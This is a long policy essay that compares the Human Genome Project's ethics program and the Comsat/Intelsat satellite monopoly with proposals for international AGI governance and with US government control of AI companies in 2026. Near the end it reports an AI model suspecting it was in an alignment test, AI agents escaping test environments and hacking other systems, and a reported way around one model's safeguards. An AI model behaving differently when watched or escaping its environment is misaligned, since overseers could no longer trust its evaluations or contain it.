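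By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH's genome institute had spent more than $58 million on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genome research, and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) notes that the ELSI program made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics. The program continued after the genome was complete, and its budget reached about $23 million in 2021.

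Critics doubted that a program inside the project could judge it independently. Watson himself said of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked," according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's objection that ELSI concentrated on the consequences of genetic research and did too little to steer the research itself. Some scientists, by contrast, thought studying consequences was a poor use of the project's money.

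The law protected ELSI's funding but not its advisers' independence from the people running the project. ELSI awarded grants and also had a working group of outside experts who developed policy on subjects such as privacy and insurance. Collins vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics, and its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest in 1996. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be some limits to its autonomy. An outside review then recommended moving broad policy questions to a new federal committee, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed.

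The grants produced thousands of articles and books, and some of the work reached lawmakers. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which protects Americans from genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers, and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court decision against patents on natural human genes. The program's influence is hard to measure because Dolan and colleagues work in the field it supports and many other people campaigned for the same changes. Even they concluded that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy.

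## Satellite communications under a chartered monopoly

Celera and the public genome laboratories duplicated much of each other's work. The United States instead chartered one company, Comsat, for communications satellites and made it the American partner in a single international system, Intelsat. Comsat had private shareholders, but the president appointed some of its directors, and the FCC, which already oversaw AT&T, regulated it too. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

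### Why not AT&T or a government agency?

A communications satellite picks up a radio signal from one ground station, amplifies it and sends it down to another. In the mid-1950s John Pierce of Bell Labs estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable carried 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million. In 1960 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to launch an experimental satellite, intending to build a working system soon afterward. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, the request surprised the government, which had no policy to deal with it.

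AT&T's satellite, Telstar, used a medium orbit. Satellites at that height move across the sky, so continuous service needs dozens of them and expensive antennas to track them. Hughes Aircraft was working on a geosynchronous satellite, which circles the Earth once a day at 22,300 miles above the equator and so appears to stay still. Three could cover most of the world, but in 1960 nobody had flown one.

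Most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did, and the State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments about satellites. The military preferred geosynchronous satellites because they worked with simpler ground stations, according to Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the administration also expected AT&T to drive out competitors such as Hughes.

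Officials disagreed about what to do instead. The State and Justice Departments favored public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it thought legislation would take too long. In the Senate, Estes Kefauver argued for public ownership and Robert Kerr wanted the telephone companies to take the lead. Kennedy proposed a compromise in which a new private company would operate under government supervision, and Congress passed it after a filibuster by Kefauver.

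Whalen, in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, doubts that the industry needed this help. He found that AT&T and Hughes had developed most of the technology privately and that a market already existed. In his view, the government stepped in to show that its spending on space would have practical results. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that relying on AT&T would probably have been the fastest way to get an international service, though not a global one.

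### Comsat's charter

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized a for-profit corporation that would not be a government agency. The Act reserved half the shares for telephone and telegraph companies approved by the FCC and left the rest for other investors. Each group elected six directors, and the U.S. president appointed three more with the Senate's consent. No telephone company could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of its group's seats. AT&T also could not include its voting shares in its rate base, which kept it from charging telephone customers for a return on them.

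The government's three directors on the fifteen-member board could not outvote those elected by shareholders, so its main powers over Comsat lay outside the board. The FCC approved the satellites' technical design, enforced competitive bidding and had to make sure that lower costs led to lower prices. The president supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments. If the Secretary of State decided that a link to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to begin proceedings to require one.

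Comsat raised $200 million from its first share sale in 1964, enough for dozens of medium-orbit satellites. By then Hughes had shown that its satellite design worked, and Comsat chose it over a joint offer from AT&T and RCA. Pelton (2025), who worked at Comsat in the 1960s and later at Intelsat, stresses in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Comsat bought its satellites at fixed prices from competing manufacturers. Comsat's monopoly therefore covered running the satellites but not building them, whereas the Bell System bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary.

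### Shares and votes in Intelsat

A global system needed ground stations abroad and international agreement on radio frequencies. American officials first considered a separate deal with each country, but the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization. On 20 August 1964 the first governments signed an agreement creating Intelsat. Each government could join the accompanying commercial agreement itself or choose a telephone company or post office to join instead, and the United States chose Comsat. The participants in the commercial agreement jointly owned the satellites, while each country could own its ground stations.

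Each member paid a percentage of the costs, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. The first quotas were based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 percent for Comsat, 8.4 percent for Britain and 6.1 percent each for France and West Germany. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 percent in total, and every existing quota would shrink in proportion. If they had taken the full 17 percent, Comsat would still have had 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61).

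Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, as long as enough other members attended. But on 14 subjects, including satellite types, budgets, prices and large contracts, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so even with their support Comsat needed some European votes. If members could not agree within 60 days on the design of the first global system, or on its budget, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent. The Europeans could therefore delay the first system but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

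Comsat also managed Intelsat, drafting its budgets, recommending designs and placing contracts. This created a conflict of interest when NASA needed to communicate with its ships during space missions and offered to pay for a slightly improved satellite. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that building this satellite would delay a much larger one that Switzerland and other European countries could use. The committee's chairman, John Johnson, was a Comsat vice president, and he persuaded the other members to build NASA's satellite first.

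The Europeans had accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and the 1964 agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements. After two years of negotiation, a new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, no matter how much the United States used the system, and Comsat's term as manager ended in 1979. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), each member's investment now depended on its actual use of the system. Countries had one vote each in a new assembly, but a board whose seats depended on investment ran the system from day to day. Members could also set up regional satellite systems if they followed a set procedure.

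### Global coverage and cheaper circuits

Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965. It had almost ten times the capacity of a transatlantic cable at nearly a tenth of the price. Intelsat's founders had aimed for global coverage in late 1967 but achieved it in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the Moon landing. By the early 1980s Intelsat had more than 100 members and 25,000 telephone circuits. Calls between South America and Africa no longer had to pass through North America and Europe.

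A country that joined Intelsat still needed a ground station, which in the early years required a dish about 100 feet across and could cost $10 million. The White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) told federal agencies to encourage the construction of stations in poorer countries. Intelsat also charged everyone the same rate for the same type of service, which kept prices in developing countries much lower than they would otherwise have been.

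The yearly wholesale price of a circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s. The cost of living rose by about 125 percent in that time, so the real fall was 93 percent. But according to Pelton, many of the telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat kept their own prices high, either to subsidize other services or to bring in foreign currency. The FCC had a duty to see that American customers received the savings, but it had no authority over foreign telephone monopolies.

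### The technology America withheld

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to build equipment for the shared system. The agreement did not cover rockets or launch technology. Since the United States controlled almost all the rockets available to Western countries, a country that wanted its own satellites usually needed American help to launch them.

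Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, offered in *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) to assist Europe's rocket program, subject to American policies on foreign satellites and the spread of missiles. *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) confirmed that officials could refuse satellites, parts or launches to any country whose plans conflicted with the single global system. The policy did not restrict ground stations or ordinary scientific publications.

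These limits delayed rivals for only a few years. France and West Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and Europe flew its own rocket, Ariane, in 1979. Pelton traces Ariane partly to a desire to sell launches to Intelsat.

### Competition and the 2001 privatization

Intelsat's technology improved quickly despite its protection from rivals. By 1971 one of its satellites could carry 4,000 telephone circuits, compared with Early Bird's 240, and new digital methods later increased capacity further. Manufacturers still had to compete for Intelsat's orders. Comsat had less incentive to improve, because regulators based its profits on its investment. Pelton, who led a group working to reduce Intelsat's charges, remembered a colleague joking about an invention called "Bust Us" that would make the satellites ten times as efficient and so force the company to cut its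 prices by a factor of ten.

New uses for satellites developed more slowly inside the United States. The television network ABC proposed a satellite for distributing programs in 1965, but the first American domestic satellite did not fly until 1974, two years after Canada's. Several companies then entered the market, and Whalen credits their satellites with making cable television's rapid growth possible. The 1962 Act had allowed domestic satellite services, so Comsat's charter does not fully explain the delay.

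In 1983 American companies began applying to compete with Intelsat on international routes. President Reagan approved competition the following year, but his administration tried to limit the newcomers to private business networks. Companies could easily evade this limit by routing ordinary calls through their office switchboards. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable opened in 1988 and removed most of the satellites' price advantage.

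Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices on busy routes, and its equal-pricing rule extended the cuts to poorer countries that had no other supplier. Rich members became less willing to support this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win allies. According to notes in the U.S. Code, many of the 1962 Act's provisions lapsed in March 2000. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Later owners had it take on heavy debt, and it went bankrupt. Its Luxembourg rival SES bought it in July 2025.

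A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remains. Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) concerns a treaty amendment that ITSO's members approved in 2007 to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies they consider their common heritage.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Hadshar and MacAskill proposed Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Other writers had used the Manhattan Project as a model, but Hadshar and MacAskill expected AGI to be mainly a commercial technology. Intelsat's members invested money, received a return and used the service, so they had commercial as well as political reasons to cooperate.

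MacAskill later drafted a treaty, published in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill left it out to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, fifty times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

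The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other founders together 15 percent. Countries that respected the training limit would receive 10 percent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

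The two-thirds vote might protect the allies less than it appears to, because companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. Its allies would then rely entirely on the separate requirement for the founders' agreement, which MacAskill included in his summary but omitted from the draft treaty.

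MacAskill tentatively thought an international project was the best feasible option, but worried about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He wrote that he did not currently plan to take the research further.

### Would the same bargain work for AI?

Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept an American majority in return for access and some influence. The United States could have built the system alone, yet it reached an agreement with its allies within two years of the 1962 Act. The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That dependence gives the allies more bargaining power, but Forethought notes that it could also slow negotiations.

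Communications satellites posed little risk of catastrophe. Intelsat's members agreed not to hold each other liable if a satellite failed, and none of the 14 subjects that required extra votes was about preventing harm to outsiders. Voting by investment gives the most power to the members who expect to gain most from going ahead. This system was reasonable when a failure mainly cost the investors money, but a dangerous AI system could hurt people in countries with no shares.

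American control of launches also made a single system much easier to enforce. The Soviet Union had its own rockets and started a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. An AI project could not ignore a rival as easily, because a dangerous model built elsewhere could harm its members too. China already has capable AI companies, so the project would have to win China's cooperation or restrict its access to chips.

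Comsat also started before there was a commercial satellite industry to displace. AT&T lost the chance to run its own international system, but it kept its telephone business and could buy shares in Comsat. Today's AI companies already have investors and customers. Under MacAskill's plan, a company that did not win a contract could own part of the project but might not be allowed to train its next frontier model. These companies would probably resist much harder than AT&T did.

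Military use would be another obstacle. The permanent Intelsat agreement barred specialized services for military purposes, and armed forces built separate satellites for their most sensitive communications. The same AI model could help with both office work and cyberattacks, so governments could not separate its military and civilian uses as easily. Forethought suggests giving only a few trusted countries full access to the technology, which would make the project easier to agree on but less international.

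Intelsat's temporary terms would be especially hard to copy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which progress is so fast that the first AGI project effectively becomes a world government. It favors temporary terms because nobody could design good permanent ones in advance. In 1973 the United States gave up its majority while other countries were catching up, but a country that controlled a far superior AI might see no need to renegotiate. To address this, MacAskill proposed dividing the encrypted model among the founders and giving each a switch that could shut down the project's data centers. Intelsat had no comparable safeguard, so its history cannot show whether this one would work.

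## Private AI companies under growing state control

At the end of 2026, private shareholders still own the leading American AI developers, and the companies' managers decide what to build. No government has chartered a company to build AI in the way Congress chartered Comsat for satellites. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for research out of its advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on customers, investors and the technology companies that supply their computing power. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power.

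Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. The US government buys services from private AI companies but does not finance them as it financed Los Alamos, and public shareholdings are still only proposals.

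State control over private AI companies has changed much more than their ownership. In 2026, federal officials barred one developer from military work, forced it to withdraw its two best models, and persuaded another developer to delay a public launch.

### A prediction from 2024

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI policy, predicted that the United States government would add controls on AI companies one at a time as its security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalization. They doubted that the government would take over the companies, because some of the owners were worth more than $1 trillion each and their AI research was closely tied to the rest of their business. Their thirteen groups of possible measures included monitoring, limits on customers, staff vetting, secrecy rules for research and government shareholdings. They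 expected ownership to be a last resort, since officials mainly wanted a say over particular uses such as cyberattacks and weapons.

Critics replied that a government frightened enough by superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. The prediction of soft nationalization is also hard to disprove, because almost any new regulation could count as a step toward it. But Cheng and Katzke also made the more specific prediction that Washington would avoid measures that held back American developers, because it wanted to stay ahead of China.

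### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The conflict began with a contract dispute in which the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority.

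The Department of War cited its legal authority a few days later, in two letters that relied on different procurement laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* identifies them as section 3252 of title 10, a defense statute, and section 4713 of title 41, from a law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, which disagreed.

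In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

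The judges in Washington disagreed about what kind of danger the law covers. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If openly enforcing restrictions counts as a supply-chain risk, any company that sells AI to the military can lose that business for setting conditions on how the AI is used.

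Lin's ruling is still in effect, but the Washington appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

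### Mythos and the June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that look after critical software. The Cairo Review argued that Anthropic had thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. The decision could also support the private model, since the company held back a valuable product without any law or order requiring it to.

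By early June there were reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. At the time, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was fighting in court to exclude the company.

Mythos also divided the White House over how closely to regulate such models. A draft executive order in May would have required 90 days of testing before release, but the administration scrapped it, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme for early government access. The NSA's director would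 use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the government would help choose, received it.

The order stated that nothing in this part of it authorized a mandatory license or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explained that to create a permit system, the president would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or get a new one from Congress.

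The classified test covers only hacking, so a model would not count as a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for broader mandatory tests by an outside body. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers he wanted them to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favoritism.

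### The letter that withdrew two models

Two days later the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models without any such process. The company had just launched Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5. British and American evaluators had both examined Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. On Friday 12 June, a Commerce Department letter ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

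The two sides explained the order very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other companies' public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That makes the order look less like a safety rule, though the danger may still have been real.

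The government used export control law, which it had never before applied to the use of an AI model. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can notify a single company by private letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules also treat that as an export to the person's home country, known as a "deemed export."

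It is unclear whether answering a question counts as releasing technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a message to Anthropic's servers and gets a reply, but never sees the model's weights or code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

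The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But distillation is slow and indirect, much like recovering source code from object code. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That argument would better justify blocking particular answers than blocking all use by foreigners. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many of its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

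Rozenshtein considered the order plausible on its face, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review called the legal basis novel and uncertain.

No company has yet had to settle the question. A legal technology firm sued on 23 June. Officials allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some users on 27 June, MeriTalk reported, and the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government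 standoff* (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### GPT-5.6 and the case that this is licensing

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company did this at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users and defenders against cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had announced a plan for reviewing models but had not yet finished it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

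This restriction had no legal basis beyond OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the threat of similar treatment made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which Conner considered equivalent to a license. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

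The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, listed things the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may also share them with foreign governments. Officials could, in theory, give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, and nobody outside would find out. Conner had no evidence that they had done this.

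Officials acted against Fable and GPT-5.6 before they had finished designing the voluntary system, using an export control letter in one case and a request in the other. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* instead says that within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

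Conner's description fits those few weeks well, since both companies needed officials' agreement before they could sell their best model to everyone. It is less clear that a settled system exists. A company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor after 1957 could read the law, attend a public hearing and see what the outside experts had advised, whereas an AI developer has no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. As a result, officials have more freedom than an ordinary licensing agency, and the public has less assurance that those officials are looking for the right dangers.

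Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a foreign government could learn what worries American officials. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review them. Conner wanted Congress to authorize temporary restrictions openly, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

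These events support most of Cheng and Katzke's prediction. Ownership stayed private, the government acted over national security, and it focused on customers and releases. They were wrong, or at least too confident, in predicting that Washington would avoid holding back American companies, since it took one of the country's best models off the market for almost three weeks. They also imagined officials choosing measures to suit each situation, but in June officials seem to have used whichever power was available. Commerce soon lifted the export controls, so increases in state control can be reversed.

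### Unreleased models and the open-weight lag

A power to block releases does not cover the models that companies keep for themselves. The leading developers all have stronger models than the ones they sell, and the public learns about them mostly through their results. GeekRadar reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, and an unreleased Claude model produced the lattice cryptography papers. Anyone can check such proofs, but they reveal little about how the company trained the model or what else it can do.

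The companies still publish mathematical results, safety tests and some research on how their models work, but they disclose much less about training. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order started at 10^26 operations, a threshold that would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

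Open-weight models also limit what blocking a release can achieve. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, found a larger gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. Raschka used general benchmark scores, so both estimates could be right.

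If a lag of six to seven months applied to Fable 5, an open-weight model would match its hacking skills between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Withholding a dangerous model could therefore give software companies several months to fix their products, but would not permanently stop others from getting the same ability. The estimate is rough because benchmark scores may not reflect what a model can do in a real attack.

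The government has few ways to restrict models that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) writes that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

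The Cairo Review warned that interventions like the Fable order could make the problem worse. A foreign business that loses access to an American model overnight has good reason to prefer a Chinese one it can run on its own machines. This is a forecast of how customers will react, and 19 days without Fable provide little evidence either way. Washington has more influence over how fast the Chinese models improve. Since 19 November it has required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this overseas computing power entirely.

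### What the companies spend on safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Safety budgets are also hard to compare between companies because the same research can make a model both safer and more useful.

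On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

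This went further than Anthropic's position in June, when it said that the world should have the option of slowing AI development but that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers would catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Measured by forgone output, the November delay is a real but modest investment in safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. That seems plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its competitors haven't stopped.

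A longer delay would probably need several companies to act together, which could violate antitrust law. A company may slow down by itself, but an agreement among competitors to produce less looks like a cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

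Speaking in favor of a slowdown is not agreeing to one, and Anthropic decided on its later delay independently. But the lawsuit gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage even legitimate talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, without also letting them divide up the market.

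### Who can hold the companies to account?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist pressure for profit. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its business, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of that company's board. But a board with complete legal authority over a company can still be unable to use it if staff and investors can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days employees and investors had forced his return.

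Securities filings give outsiders reliable figures for the first time, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. Without Anthropic's filing, the public would not know the size of its spending commitments. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so companies must disclose a danger mainly when it might affect the value of their shares.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers. Neither can stop a launch on its own authority. Their work is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the British institute reported in December that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested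 may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results are weaker evidence than they used to be.

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over dangerous experiments inside companies,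 which American controls on releases don't cover either.

Outsiders therefore depend heavily on employees. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

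The public cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI investigated its own staff and outsiders have not seen the evidence. A company needs rules to protect secrets that a competitor or a spy could use, but those rules can also stop an evaluator from learning about a hazard. OpenAI's employees have no forum comparable to the 1972 public hearing where researchers from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories testified about their doubts under cross-examination.

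### How China steers its laboratories

China's leading AI companies are mostly private. According to The Cairo Review, the government steers them through procurement, model registration and computing power, reviews their data and cybersecurity practices, and can give them informal instructions through Communist Party channels.

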